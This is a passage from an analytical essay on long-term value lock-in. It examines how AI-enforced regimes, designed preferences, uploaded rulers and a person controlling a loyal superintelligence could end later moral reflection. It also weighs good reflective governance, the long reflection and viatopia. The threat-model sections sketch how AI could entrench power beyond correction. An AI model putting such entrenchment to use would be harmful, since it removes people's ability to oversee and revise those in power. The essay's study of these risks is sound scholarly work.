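Several of the routes MacAskill describes need little or no policing. The first is to design the next generation. He expects that most future beings will be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and that parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. He thinks the citizens of a dictatorship after AGI would more probably support it than secretly hate it, as people tend to imagine, because someone had designed them to support it. The regime could let them read whatever they liked and would have no need to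 watch them, because nothing they read could turn them against their ruler.

This could happen without a dictator. MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, it depends on new people whose elders have not fixed their views. Well-meaning parents might end that progress by making sure that their children shared the moral beliefs of the day.

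People might also modify themselves. Someone could adopt a preference to obey a certain religious teacher, and a second preference to keep the first. The second protects the first because the person would see any change as a loss. Others would again be unable to influence this person, this time because of the person's own choice. MacAskill thinks ordinary social pressure could lead people to do this, for instance to make themselves permanently unable to tolerate views that their community condemns. This would matter for the long run only if those people also held power for a very long time.

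Reflection can also fail because a ruler never hears opposing arguments. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Everyone he consulted would share his blind spots, and anyone who could see his mistakes would lack the power to correct them. This barrier is less secure than a self-protecting preference, though, because a ruler who became curious could still look for critics.

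MacAskill's last route involves territory that nobody can conquer. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until someone invented a way to overcome them. If defence still had the advantage when there was nothing left to invent, borders might never move again except by agreement. He thinks this could happen in space, if a star system is much easier to hold than to seize. Whoever settled the stars first, or was richest when governments auctioned them, could keep them indefinitely. Settlement might also happen early, since he estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's energy output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy.

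In this case each owner might go on reflecting for ever and use its own stars accordingly. But nobody could change the division itself without the owners' consent, even if people later decided that "finders keepers" had been a terrible rule.

### Lock-in escape velocity

Nobody needs to have all of this in place at the start. MacAskill describes leaders of a world government who can make it very likely that they stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to find ways to secure another 20 years, then use those 20 to secure another 40. If the periods keep doubling, 17 of them add up to about 1.3 million years. MacAskill calls this reaching lock-in escape velocity.

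The argument depends on how high a probability "very probable" means. If the leaders had a 95 per cent chance of getting through each period, they would have only about a 42 per cent chance of getting through all 17. As with the immortal dictator who might change his mind, the risk has to keep falling if the process is to go on indefinitely. If the chance of failure starts at 5 per cent and halves each period, the leaders have about a 90 per cent chance of never losing power. So the idea works if the leaders learn to protect themselves faster than the periods lengthen. That is plausible if AI research keeps giving them better tools, but the doubling does not guarantee it.

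The point of no return may therefore come long before anyone has the technology for permanent control. MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to reach escape velocity. He even considers it possible that the American founders did so, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds the founders' liberal values into institutions that AI enforces.

The gradual version also makes the motives easier to understand. Finnveden and colleagues note that AGI could speed up technological and political change so much that leaders would need unusual stability just to survive their own natural lifetimes. MacAskill adds that surveillance could protect everyone from home-made biological weapons while also protecting those in charge. Whatever people value, holding on to power for a bit longer helps them to promote it, and giving it up can look reckless if fascists might take over next.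 Leaders who start by protecting their own positions may go on to protect particular laws as well. A civilisation could lose later reflection in this way without anyone proposing to end it.

### Selection with no ruler

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) argues that MacAskill mixes up two processes that could stop a civilisation's values from changing. In the first, an immortal power with stable values takes over. In the second, nobody takes over, many groups compete for a very long time, and the values that most help their holders survive and spread become the most common.

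Even a small growth advantage can be enough to shut out reflection. Suppose that groups who never stop to reflect grow by 0.1% relative to everyone else each century. If reflective and unreflective groups start out equal in number, the unreflective will outnumber the reflective by about 22,000 to one after a million years, though nobody chose that result and everyone might regret it. Each group may be free to think and able to change its own ways, but any group that acts on its conclusions in a way that slows its growth will shrink relative to the rest. People can't change the overall outcome because they can't coordinate, and if thinking itself uses resources that growth needs, reflection will slowly disappear too.

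MacAskill worried about this in the book, and suggested institutions that would limit competition between values and give people time to deliberate. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to do that could easily become the immortal ruler that MacAskill fears. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such a power than under free competition. He also doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much in the past. His warning applies to any plan to protect reflection by force, since whoever protects it has to be very hard to overthrow.

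He is also sceptical of the takeover story. He argues that immortality doesn't produce stable values, because firms, clubs, cities and nations can go on indefinitely and their values often change. Software is immortal too, and it tends to degrade. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on immortality alone, but it is less effective against Finnveden and colleagues. They accept that AI systems might drift, and to deal with it they propose votes, supervision and regular resets, although no firm or nation has ever been able to reset its founders.

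A related objection is that evolution speeds up once people can redesign themselves and their successors, so those who have frozen their values may fall behind those who can still change. But an agent with fixed goals can still change its methods. A group whose only unchangeable aim is to spread its religion can adopt every new engine and weapon. Finnveden and colleagues think that if AI systems become equally good at serving any goal, values will mostly stop affecting who wins.

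The objection is stronger against an institution that guards its values by avoiding new ideas or halting technology, since it gives up new methods as well as the chance to reconsider its values. Such an institution could probably survive only if it had no serious rivals or held territory that nobody could take. So among evenly matched competitors, we should expect fixed goals more often than a general ban on inquiry. And if the flexible agents did win, they might be the ones readiest to adopt whatever values helped them grow, rather than the ones who reflected best.

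### Whether the effects would wash out

Even if all these mechanisms are possible, something unforeseen might undo them. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023) models this worry with "exogenous nullifying events", after which the state of the world no longer depends on whether some earlier effort succeeded. Suppose reformers are trying to prevent a world tyranny. If they fail, a revolution may later overthrow it anyway, and if they succeed, a coup may still install it later. Their effort matters in the long run only if both the tyranny and its absence would last.

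If these events arrive at a constant average rate of $r$ per year, the chance that an effect survives for $t$ years is

$$e^{-rt}.$$

If one event occurs every thousand years on average, an effect has about one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand years. Tarsney uses the model to compare spending $1 million on reducing existential risk with spending it on public health in poor countries. He deliberately makes most of his assumptions unfavourable to the long-term option. If humanity stays on Earth, reducing existential risk does more good only when $r$ is below about 1.2 in 100 million. If humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, the threshold rises to about 1.35 in 10,000.

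He suspects that $r$ is higher for reforms of institutions or values than for extinction, because people can more easily undo a reform, or achieve it later if they fail now. That fits the historical record, but he supports it mainly by calling it intuitive. Finnveden and colleagues in effect argue that AGI could lower $r$ by removing one kind of nullifying event after another, including invasion, succession, revolt and new ideas. They disagree about how low $r$ could go, and no past regime had the tools that AGI would provide.

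Uncertainty about $r$ also weakens the objection. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a new world order faces one such event per century on average, and a 10 per cent chance that it faces one per million years. Its effects will probably be gone within a few centuries, but their expected duration is about 100,000 years, nearly all of which comes from the 10 per cent chance that the order is stable. So people who think most attempts at lock-in would fail can still have good reason to worry about them.

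People who care about the very long term still commonly worry that the effects of their actions will wash out. In a forum post from May, *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) wrote that the effects of actions tend to disappear, often within years. She accepted that immortal dictators would make lock-in more likely, but argued that new technology has often upset the balance of power and that advanced AI will bring unusually fast technological change. When a commenter suggested that the first settlers of space might lock in their values, she expected that later, faster probes would overtake the early ones. She also doubted whether her intuitions about persistence were worth much in a world that superintelligent AI had made unrecognisable.

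MacAskill replied to Hutchinson the next day that he saw a less than 1 per cent chance of an event by 2100 that prevents life from Earth from ever spreading to the stars. He thinks that if AI took over, it would settle space itself, and that if a pandemic killed everyone, another species capable of technology would probably evolve. He saw a more than 50 per cent chance of an event by 2100 that meaningfully affects how good Earth's civilisation is in the long run. He accepted that this second figure is lower if it covers only events whose effects people could predict, but thought it would still be higher than the first.

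Another commenter, Ben Millwood, argued that survival isn't as special in its lasting effects as it looks. Preventing extinction this century has a huge long-term effect only if the risk later falls and stays very low, since otherwise extinction has only been delayed. Those who expect the risk to fall usually point to space settlement, because no single disaster could then reach everyone. But if distance protects scattered settlements from disasters, it may also protect their ideas and social structures from outside influence. Millwood conceded that someone could still reasonably think that only survival will last.

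His argument makes it hard for anyone who thinks space settlement would make survival permanent to dismiss lock-in. MacAskill's figures are personal judgements, and they cover much more than the loss of later reflection. For example, whether the United States or China leads the world after superintelligence could count as an event that meaningfully affects the long run, even if people under either could still examine every important question and act on their answers. So someone could accept his 50 per cent and still think it unlikely that people will lose the ability to rethink important questions this century.

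## Good reflective governance as a stable state that stays open

Cotton-Barratt thinks good reflective governance could last because the people running it would want to keep hearing objections, whereas an institution that fears new ideas can last by shutting them out. If he is right, a civilisation could stay in one state for millions of years without losing later reflection, and good reflective governance would be an exception to what he claims about other stable states.

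### Why a good process would keep itself going

*Beyond Maxipok* briefly argues that people who decide well care how things turn out, and that most of what happens will depend on decisions others make after them. So by their own standards, it is important to leave those others at least as well equipped to decide as they are, and to avoid major traps. Their successors will have the same reason to do the same for the next generation. Cotton-Barratt adds that the process need not be good yet, as long as it is good enough to become good.

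Almost any agent with a goal, including the thoughtful paperclipper, has a similar reason to choose its successors carefully. The paperclipper passes on a fixed goal, so it would see a successor who stopped caring about paperclips as a disaster. People in good reflective governance instead pass on an ability to find mistakes, including mistakes in their own values, so they hope for successors who disagree with them for good reasons.

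This gives people a motive to keep the process going, but they may still fail. They have to recognise a better successor, have the power to install it, and hold off rivals who spend less time thinking. Every generation will also make new mistakes. Suppose a civilisation's values and institutions contain $M$ serious mistakes, and each generation corrects a fraction $c$ of those it inherits and adds $m$ new ones. The next generation then inherits

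$$(1-c)M + m,$$

and the number eventually settles at $m/c$. If each generation adds two mistakes and corrects 10 per cent, a civilisation that starts with 100 will end up with 20. If it corrects only 1 per cent, it will end up with 200.

Some mistakes also make it harder to correct the others. Suppose people make two new mistakes per generation. They correct 10 per cent of their mistakes per generation while they have fewer than 150, but only 1 per cent once they have more, because by then the mistakes include bad schools and a timid press. A civilisation that starts with 140 mistakes will end up with about 20, and one that starts with 160 will end up with about 200. Both end points are stable. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how good governance might sustain itself only if a civilisation already corrects its mistakes fast enough. The argument depends on ours doing so, which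 nobody has shown.

### What lasts and what can change

The habit of looking for mistakes and the means of correcting them have to last, but almost everything that people conclude along the way can change. The things that have to last include people who are free to criticise, decision-makers who can be persuaded by good criticism, and enough power to act on it. Physics is a bit like this, in that physicists replaced Newton's theory of gravity with Einstein's but went on checking predictions against measurements. Someone in 1800 could reasonably have expected physicists to be testing theories in 1950 without knowing which theories they would believe.

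The separation isn't complete, because nobody can judge an objection without some standard of what counts as a good reason. In *AI strategy given the need for good reflection*, Cotton-Barratt says that an AI system would need reasonable starting points as well as skill at moral reflection. People can revise their starting points too, but probably only a few at a time. A society that gave up honesty and fair hearings all at once would have no good way to find out whether that had been a mistake.

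### Flaws that nobody notices

People don't have to see all their flaws to correct them. A chemist can ask a colleague to repeat her experiments without knowing which result is wrong. A flaw in the ability to notice flaws is harder to correct. *The Long (Self-)Correction* says that humans aren't ready to build extremely powerful technologies partly because they are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy and don't realise how bad they are. Fixing such flaws would take a long process that might not succeed. People who overrate their own judgement might also think they had reached good reflective governance when they hadn't, and then stop looking for what was missing.

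Intelligence and effort may not help much. Stocker's sceptical 2020 essay *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* gives the example of Aristotle, who thought as hard about ethics as anyone and still defended slavery, perhaps because his society depended on it. Future philosophers might just as blindly defend whatever their own society depends on.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, describes a more specific blind spot. Societies have often stopped mistreating a group because its members protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens can't do any of that, and neither can people who don't exist yet, although some of the biggest decisions about the future concern how many people there should be. It may also become possible to design digital minds that enjoy servitude and never complain about it, even if it is bad for them. A government that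 waited for complaints would miss these wrongs, however willing it was to respond. So good reflective governance would have to include people whose job is to look for wrongs that no victim reports. Even then it could miss some, and the argument that it corrects itself is weakest for wrongs of this kind.

### How wide the basin is

Cotton-Barratt thinks the basin of good reflective governance is "not vanishingly narrow". He isn't too worried that other humans, given the chance to reflect, would end up as alien to him as paperclippers. He says this is an intuition rather than a careful argument.

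He has offered some support for it elsewhere, arguing that when people reflect, they often reach conclusions they could have justified to their former selves. He also expects his views to move towards those of clever people who have thought longer than he has, more than theirs would move towards his. But this evidence comes mostly from people whose cultures overlap with his, and he is far from sure what it shows. He put a 40 per cent chance on each human ending up with significantly different values after full reflection. He gave 15 per cent to many humans agreeing with one another for reasons peculiar to humanity, and 45 per cent to a wider agreement that some alien minds would share.

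In *Science-informed normativity* (2022), Richard Ngo asks what happens when people have to restate their values in terms of a new scientific picture of the world. Someone who cares about survival, for example, might have to decide what survival means once minds can be copied. Very similar values might end up far apart because small details of the restatement matter, or very different values might turn out to describe parts of the same thing. Ngo has defended the view that values would diverge, which would make the basin narrow.

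Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that today's agreement will last. People may agree now only because they have done so little moral reflection. Their views could diverge as they reflect more, just as two people who set off from the same spot in directions one degree apart will be about 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres, but 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. Much of what people now agree in valuing, such as health, is also useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they prefer will both want to cure malaria. But with much more advanced technology, the first might want to fill the universe with undifferentiated bliss, in beings with hardly any preferences to satisfy.

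They ask whether most people with power would come to accept the right moral view and act on it. Cotton-Barratt needs only one good process to be in charge. But their argument still counts against a wide basin. If careful people who start with similar views end up with very different ones, most starting points that look good today will lead somewhere else.

His fallback, that we have no strong reason now to prefer one adequate process to another, doesn't fully solve this. Someone could be indifferent between ten processes because each has the same small chance of leading to a great future. Cotton-Barratt accepts something close to this, since he thinks that if humans' considered values diverge, the world is much less likely to end up near the ideal by his standards, even if it survives. Trade between groups could recover some of the loss. Allowing for both agreement and compromise, MacAskill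 puts the expected value of the future, if civilisation survives, at 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be. If nearly all of that value comes from futures close to the best possible, the probability of such a future is also roughly 5 to 10 per cent, which is low but not negligible.

### Missing and harmful ingredients

Anyone who set up a reflective process today might leave out something essential or put in something harmful. Cotton-Barratt is more afraid of leaving something out, because people who reflect well should eventually recognize a pointless rule but might never notice that something important is missing.

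The harm an omission does depends on whether people could later work out the missing part. Cotton-Barratt imagines one society that values paperclips above all and another that values staples. Both would probably ban theft, because a society with less theft produces more of either. So founders who forgot to ban theft would do little lasting harm. But neither society would have that reason to care about the suffering of creatures that are no use to it. If concern for them can't be derived from anything else, a society that began without it might reflect for ever and never acquire it. Omissions are therefore most dangerous if the basin is narrow.

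*AI strategy given the need for good reflection* suggests giving an AI system a great deal of what people have written and said about what they value, much as adults point things out to children, and leaving it to infer what really matters. Cotton-Barratt concedes that important things could still be missing.

He worries less about harmful ingredients than about missing ones, but admits that some harmful ingredients could be "cancerous", distorting a good process from the inside. A rule that everyone must fast on Fridays would be a nuisance only until people repealed it, but a rule that anyone who criticises the founders loses the vote would disqualify the people most likely to repeal it. So his reason for fearing omissions more holds only when people remain free to criticise the harmful ingredients. His ranking seems right for well-meaning founders, who are more likely to forget something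 than to sabotage their own project. It is doubtful for founders who want to stay in power, because they have a motive to include rules that protect themselves.

Cotton-Barratt wouldn't commit to a version of good reflective governance now because of this ignorance about the ingredients. He would rather encourage truth-seeking, cooperation, sincerity and moral action across society, build tools that help with them, and study what good reflective governance might look like, in case someone soon has to choose. The risk is that a bad process could take over while we wait. Suppose a version chosen today had a 30 per cent chance of being adequate, and one chosen after fifty years of study had a 60 per cent chance. Waiting would be better as long as the chance of a bad process taking over first was below one half.

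He also prefers routes that make many people wiser and better at coordinating. They might eventually choose to hand control to a single superintelligent system, but the civilisation would already be in a basin of reflection by then, rather than entering one by accident as it gave up control.

### Why reflection can settle on the wrong thing

Moorhouse and MacAskill say that a surprising number of draft readers of the Forethought essay thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of producing a mostly great future. In these readers' view, the dictator would work out what was valuable, come to want it, and largely succeed in bringing it about.

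Whether this would happen depends on the dictator's motive. Philosophers distinguish wanting to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, from wanting some particular thing that one believes is best. Suppose he loves his nation's glory and believes that nothing matters more. If he cares about glory only because he thinks it is best, an argument that he is wrong could change his plans. But if he cares about glory for its own sake, he is like the thoughtful paperclipper, and philosophy will change only how he pursues it.

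Even a ruler with the better motive could start too far from good reflective governance to reach it. In the example where the boundary is 150 mistakes, the civilisation that starts with 160 corrects one or two in every generation, but never enough to escape. Cotton-Barratt expects worlds like these to end up mostly as fine or bad futures, with little chance of getting out. Their rulers would have the same reason as anyone else to pass power to successors who think as well as they do, so the argument that good reflective governance is stable also applies to its failed versions.

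### A long reflection before acting

Ord and MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection" to avoid settling too early. *Long reflection*, an encyclopaedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as the second of three stages. Humanity first reduces existential risk drastically, then works out what is of value, and only then starts to fulfil its potential. One description, reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection*, allows "perhaps tens of thousands of years" for the second stage and suggests holding it before a decision such as whether to spread to the stars. Ord has written of centuries or more, and MacAskill once mentioned a million years.

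Cotton-Barratt's idea is close to this, but he avoids the name because reflection might never be a separate phase. People might keep reflecting into the deep future as new questions come up, acting on some answers while still looking for others.

In 2021, Hanson called the long reflection a crazy idea. He argued that many small choices, each harmless and local, add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Because such change is normal, preventing it for centuries would take a real world government and global coordination "vastly stronger and more intrusive" than preventing nuclear war or pandemics would. He also thought that people would get used to a static world of debate and come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going for ever. For example, if 100 groups all had to agree and each had an independent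 99 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance of ending it would be only about 37 per cent.

Some people replied online that a long reflection could allow changes that are very hard to reverse, as long as it forbade irreversible ones and kept truth-seeking at its core. But given enough money and coordination, people could undo almost anything short of extinction, so somebody would have to decide how hard a change had to be to reverse before it was forbidden, and have the power to enforce that decision. Others pointed out that most societies in history changed very slowly, so people may be better suited to a static world than Hanson thinks. That is true, but most of those societies had few powerful inventions to turn down. A long reflection might have to stop people from using a treatment for ageing that already worked.

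Another reply was that the likely alternatives are worse, since people proposed the idea to avoid extinction or a dystopia. That could justify accepting a world government, but it wouldn't make one easier to remove. Ord would prefer only the binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering humanity's future. Those rules might make people safe, but they wouldn't stop the gradual, ordinary changes that Hanson describes.

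Stocker objects to the order of the stages. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war might require a global government or a single dominant power, and whether to create one is the sort of question the long reflection is supposed to answer. If the first group to explore the galaxy stood to gain enormously, someone would be tempted to break the agreement, and only authoritarian institutions could stop them. He considers the reply that powerful computers could finish the thinking in days, but notes that people could make irreversible mistakes while building them.

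Critics also worry that a static society would reason badly. In trade and engineering, people suffer for acting on some false beliefs, and growth lets people gain without taking from others. Without trade, engineering and growth, moral argument could become a way to fight over fixed shares. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill hoped that fairly free migration would help show which societies were better, but he also suggested possible limits on any country's population. If the most attractive country had reached its limit, nobody else could move there, and migration would reveal much less.

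These objections are strongest against a period in which people think and postpone acting. Good reflective governance could let cities, technologies and customs keep changing, and postpone only a few decisions, such as how to divide up the stars. It would still need enough power to stop anyone from making those decisions alone. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill proposes short, renewable pauses, which would require less power at the outset.

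### Viatopia

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of "viatopia", his word in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) for a halfway stage at which a society is on course for a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. He thinks people can identify a good position for a civilisation before they know its destination, just as lost hikers know to climb to higher ground, where they can see more, even if they don't know where they should end up.

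He contrasts this with designing an ideal society, which has a bad record because later generations usually find the design appalling. He also contrasts it with solving the most urgent problems one by one, which gives little help when many huge problems arrive together, for instance in deciding whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. His provisional list of what viatopia might contain begins with things that are useful whatever people are aiming for, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge and very low catastrophic risk. It also includes conditions that help a society to steer, such as keeping many futures possible, debates in which better arguments win over time, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

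Viatopia and good reflective governance have much in common. Each counts as a success only if it leads to an excellent future, so nobody inside can be sure of having reached either. But a viatopia is a stage on the way and need not last. It also need not put any single process in charge, if groups with different values could reach a near-best future by bargaining. Cotton-Barratt's state has to keep good decision-making going for as long as important decisions remain, so permanence is a harder question for him.

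### Whether openness can be locked in

Entering good reflective governance is itself a lock-in, because it leaves nearly all other ways of making decisions very unlikely, including permanent tyranny and rule by people who have made themselves impossible to persuade. It should also make it very unlikely that a few early settlers could claim the galaxy before anyone else had considered whether they should.

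Some people would lose something they value in a civilisation committed to openness. A religious community, for example, might want a guarantee that its descendants will never doubt its teachings. The civilisation could let the community live by those teachings, but it couldn't give that guarantee if the descendants were to share in governing everyone else. So openness is not neutral between all ways of life, though it leaves far more undecided than a rule fixing what everyone must believe.

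It is less clear whether people should be able to abandon openness itself. If a guardian that nobody can remove forbids it, they can't act on a good argument for abandoning it, and they have to trust the guardian. Ruling out a single danger for ever raises the same problem. If nothing forbids it, one foolish generation could end reflection for all later ones. Cotton-Barratt's argument suggests that people who decide well would rarely want to abandon openness, because they would lose their protection against mistakes they haven't found yet.

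A society could also make abandoning openness slow but not impossible, for example by requiring three generations in a row to agree to it. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of agreeing by mistake, all three would do so about once in 8,000 tries. The real protection would be weaker, because a generation that wanted to end reflection could bring up its children to agree. The rule need not create the veto that Hanson fears, as long as it applies only to ending reflection. A simple majority could still decide to stop waiting and settle the stars, although the settlers might be impossible to call back.

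## Whether most other stable states end reflection

Cotton-Barratt gives no argument for his claim that most stable states, other than good reflective governance, may cut people off from considering things properly later. *Beyond Maxipok* describes apparent exceptions: the thoughtful paperclipper and the reflective dictatorship could keep thinking for as long as they last. But he could have argued for the claim by pointing to the ways a regime can protect itself from new ideas.

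### An argument for the claim

The argument below is a reconstruction, and he might not accept every step.

1. A state lasts for a very long time only if it withstands whatever would otherwise change it.
2. New arguments are one source of change, because they can alter what people want.
3. Unless the people in charge value correction, their cheapest defence is to block such arguments or make sure that they have no effect.
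4. In most stable states, the people in charge don't value correction.

If all four are true, most stable states end later reflection, and the main exceptions are states whose leaders want to hear about their mistakes.

The first step is nearly true by definition, although some states last without having to resist any arguments. Extinction ends reflection because no one is left to think. A division of the stars among owners who can't conquer one another could last whatever anyone thought of it.

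The second step has a gap, because arguments don't threaten every stable state. A regime that relies on loyal machines needn't care what its subjects conclude, and a ruler with unchangeable aims can't be persuaded to give them up. But if arguments can't move anyone with power, people's conclusions make no difference to what happens, and later reflection has already been lost. Where arguments can still move people with power, the state's leaders have a reason to block them, because they threaten the state.

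That reasoning leaves out leaders who hear every argument and could change course, but never find a good enough reason to. Their state lasts because reflection keeps leading back to it. If the state is excellent, it is good reflective governance, which the claim does not cover. But if the founders lacked some essential value that nobody could work out from the values they had, their state would be stable and open to argument but disappointing, and so an exception to the claim. Whether Cotton-Barratt is right about "most" depends largely on how common such states would be.

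The third step holds best for regimes without serious rivals. A regime that has to compete may need the science it would otherwise suppress. Such a regime could still make arguments harmless by choosing successors who agree with it and will never change their minds, and it could then let them read anything.

### Possible states and likely ones

Open societies could be rare among possible societies and still be likely, if enough people try to build them. The fourth step therefore can't be defended just by pointing out that a civilisation could fix any of countless sets of values, very few of which include a wish for correction. MacAskill and Assadi's comparison with car makers in *Beyond Existential Risk* illustrates the same mistake, although they were discussing how much value future people will get from their resources, not whether those people will be able to reflect.

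The comparison weakens Cotton-Barratt's claim less than it might seem to, because his claim covers only stable states other than good reflective governance. It therefore leaves out the result when people try to build an open society and fully succeed. The remaining stable states come from people who wanted something else, or who wanted openness and failed. Most of those states could end reflection even if most attempts to build an open society succeed.

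The claim that most other stable states end reflection therefore depends on how people fail to reach good reflective governance. Suppose good reflective governance has a probability of 50 per cent, closed states 30 per cent, and states that go on reflecting from a bad starting point 20 per cent. Then 60 per cent of the other stable states are closed, and the claim is true. If we swap the last two figures, only 40 per cent are closed, and the claim is false. Nobody has enough evidence to say with any confidence which case is right.

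Finnveden and colleagues offer a way to think about likelihood that doesn't involve counting states. If a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. With a yearly chance of one in a thousand, it has a 63 per cent chance of doing so within a thousand years, and a more than 99.99 per cent chance within ten thousand. Which state it enters depends on their relative chances. If $q_i$ is the yearly chance of entering state $i$, and nobody ever leaves a stable state, the probability of ending up in state $i$ is

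$$\frac{q_i}{\sum_j q_j}.$$

One closed state that a civilisation could easily fall into may therefore matter more than a thousand open ones that hardly anyone would think of building. People can also work to change the chances of ending up in each state.

Few states would be perfectly permanent, which gives some support to the claim that most other stable states end reflection. Suppose civilisations enter closed and open orders equally often, but leave a closed one after a million years on average and an open one after ten thousand. They will spend about 99 per cent of their settled time in closed orders. People who can reconsider everything have regular opportunities to abandon their way of life, so an open order should be easier to leave unless reflection keeps leading them back to it. Closed orders will therefore tend to accumulate over long enough periods. Even closed orders might not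 last for ever, since Hanson expects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that any power ruling Earth's civilisation would face alien rivals in roughly a billion years.

People in power have sometimes tried to eliminate beliefs they opposed. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill describes the crusade Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 people, and Catharism had vanished from Europe by 1350. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I had Protestants burned, and a few years later Elizabeth I executed Catholics. Finnveden and colleagues mention the pharaoh Akhenaten, who tried to stop Egyptians from worshipping any god but Aten. The old religion came back after his death, but he might have prevented that with the right means.

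Such rulers make the fourth step plausible, but many of them faced rebellion or invasion, so secure leaders may behave differently. Finnveden and colleagues also expect some groups to be so unsure what they want that they would rather leave decisions to future people and make only the conditions for good deliberation stable. They allow that almost nobody may want to build an extremely stable institution whose goal even its founders could never change. Closed states seem the more likely way for a stable order to go wrong, though the evidence is thin.

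### If reflection leads everyone to the same place

In *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future*, Nate Soares, who works on AI safety, describes researchers who think it shouldn't matter which of them shapes the future, provided they do it properly. They believe in a "path-independent attractor-well", a destination that careful people would reach from many different starting points. MacAskill and Assadi compare a similar idea to a planet's gravity. An object that passes close enough falls into orbit or crashes instead of stopping halfway. Likewise, any civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value might be pulled onward until it achieves 90 per cent.

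Strong convergence on good values makes Cotton-Barratt's claim that most other stable states end reflection more likely to be true, even though it suggests that many states would improve if they kept thinking. If everyone who reflects ends up with the same good values, any order that permanently keeps different ones must have stopped reflecting. Such closed states might be rare, but they would make up nearly all the stable states other than good reflective governance. If people's values don't converge, thoughtful societies could settle on very different values while staying willing to listen, and many of them would be exceptions to the claim. Strong convergence also makes the danger the claim describes less likely to arise. Cotton-Barratt mostly accepts convergence, so his views fit together well.

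In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill give a further reason to doubt convergence. If there is an objective moral truth, they expect it to strike most people as strange, so people may avoid learning it, or learn it and not act on it. If there is no such truth, people have little reason to end up agreeing in detail. Even two utilitarians who care only about pleasure would, to converge, have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

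One reader of MacAskill and Assadi's paper offered a more hopeful argument. People who want to do whatever is best, but are unsure what that is, can pool their information. Mathematical theorems about agreement suggest that they would then assign similar probabilities to each moral theory. These theorems normally assume that people would already agree if they had the same information, which is much of what is in dispute. The reader also accepted that the argument doesn't apply to people with more specific aims. For example, sharing information won't bring about agreement between someone who simply wants to help chickens and someone who wants to help cows.

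Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that most people want to reflect without limits. Politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice rather than whether it is wrong. Someone buying a birthday present for a partner might suspect that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they would no longer think their partner's interests deserved special weight, but they would probably buy the present anyway. Superintelligent advisers alone wouldn't change this, because people could ask them only for help with what they already wanted.

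A preference for limited reflection doesn't end later reflection if people might grow out of it. But if they pass it on reliably to everyone who later holds power, a civilisation could lose the ability to reconsider its deepest values even if it never had a tyrant or a censor.

### Rulers who might change their minds

MacAskill accepts that a global dictator might give up power or reflect at length on his values. Seth Herd is much more optimistic in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI* (2026), where he imagines one person in secure control of a loyal artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any person. He thinks past rulers did most of their harm because they were frightened, greedy or badly informed. For example, a Soviet party chief promised Khrushchev that he could triple meat production in the Ryazan region, and had so many animals slaughtered that production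 collapsed in later years. An honest and highly competent adviser would have prevented such mistakes.

Herd expects a secure ruler to hear plenty of criticism, ask the ASI whether it is fair, and gradually become a better person. Such a ruler would also be unlikely to bind himself to a fixed path, because that would mean giving up some freedom. Herd puts the chance of good or very good outcomes at 90 to 99 per cent and of very bad ones at 1 to 10 per cent, though he stresses his uncertainty.

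If Herd is right, the third step of the reconstructed argument is weaker, because rulers who can't lose power have less reason to suppress ideas. But they may still be attached to their aims. A ruler who loves his religion, for example, might fear losing his faith. Herd's own list of risks includes rulers who refuse new information for ever.

A commenter in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, a discussion of Herd's views, argued that comfort makes people complacent. People often examine their lives because something has gone wrong, and a ruler with unlimited entertainment could always distract himself instead. Each day, there might be a small chance that he asks the ASI to help him grow wiser. But he might first ask it to alter his mind in some other way, after which that chance would be practically zero.

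The formula for entering stable states also applies to this race. If the ruler has a 1 per cent chance each year of starting to reflect seriously, and a 2 per cent chance of changing himself so that he never will, he has only about a one in three chance of ever reflecting seriously. A comment on *Alignment to Evil* similarly argues that people who hope for a dictator's moral growth assume he would choose to keep a mind whose values can be changed by abstract arguments. MacAskill also expects people who become dictators to be unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. No ruler has had the security that Herd describes, so both sides are extrapolating from people in very different positions.

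Great wealth might also bring out rulers' better motives. MacAskill and Assadi discuss the idea that people's selfish wants are easier to satisfy than their moral ones. Suppose a ruler's satisfaction is

$$U = \ln x + \frac{y}{1000},$$

where $x$ is what he spends on himself and $y$ is what he spends on moral causes. An extra unit spent on himself is worth $1/x$, so he stops at 1,000 units and gives away the rest. If he has a million units, 99.9 per cent goes to moral causes, even though he cares about them only slightly.

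They point out that the ruler's causes might still be bad, such as endless temples to his favourite god, and that some selfish desires have no limit, such as a wish to collect galaxies. Today's billionaires are not an encouraging precedent, since Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that they give away only about 6 per cent of the income that their wealth could earn. Abundance would make a ruler more generous towards whatever he already believed in, but it wouldn't give him a reason to ask whether he should believe in it.

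### Goals whose meaning changes

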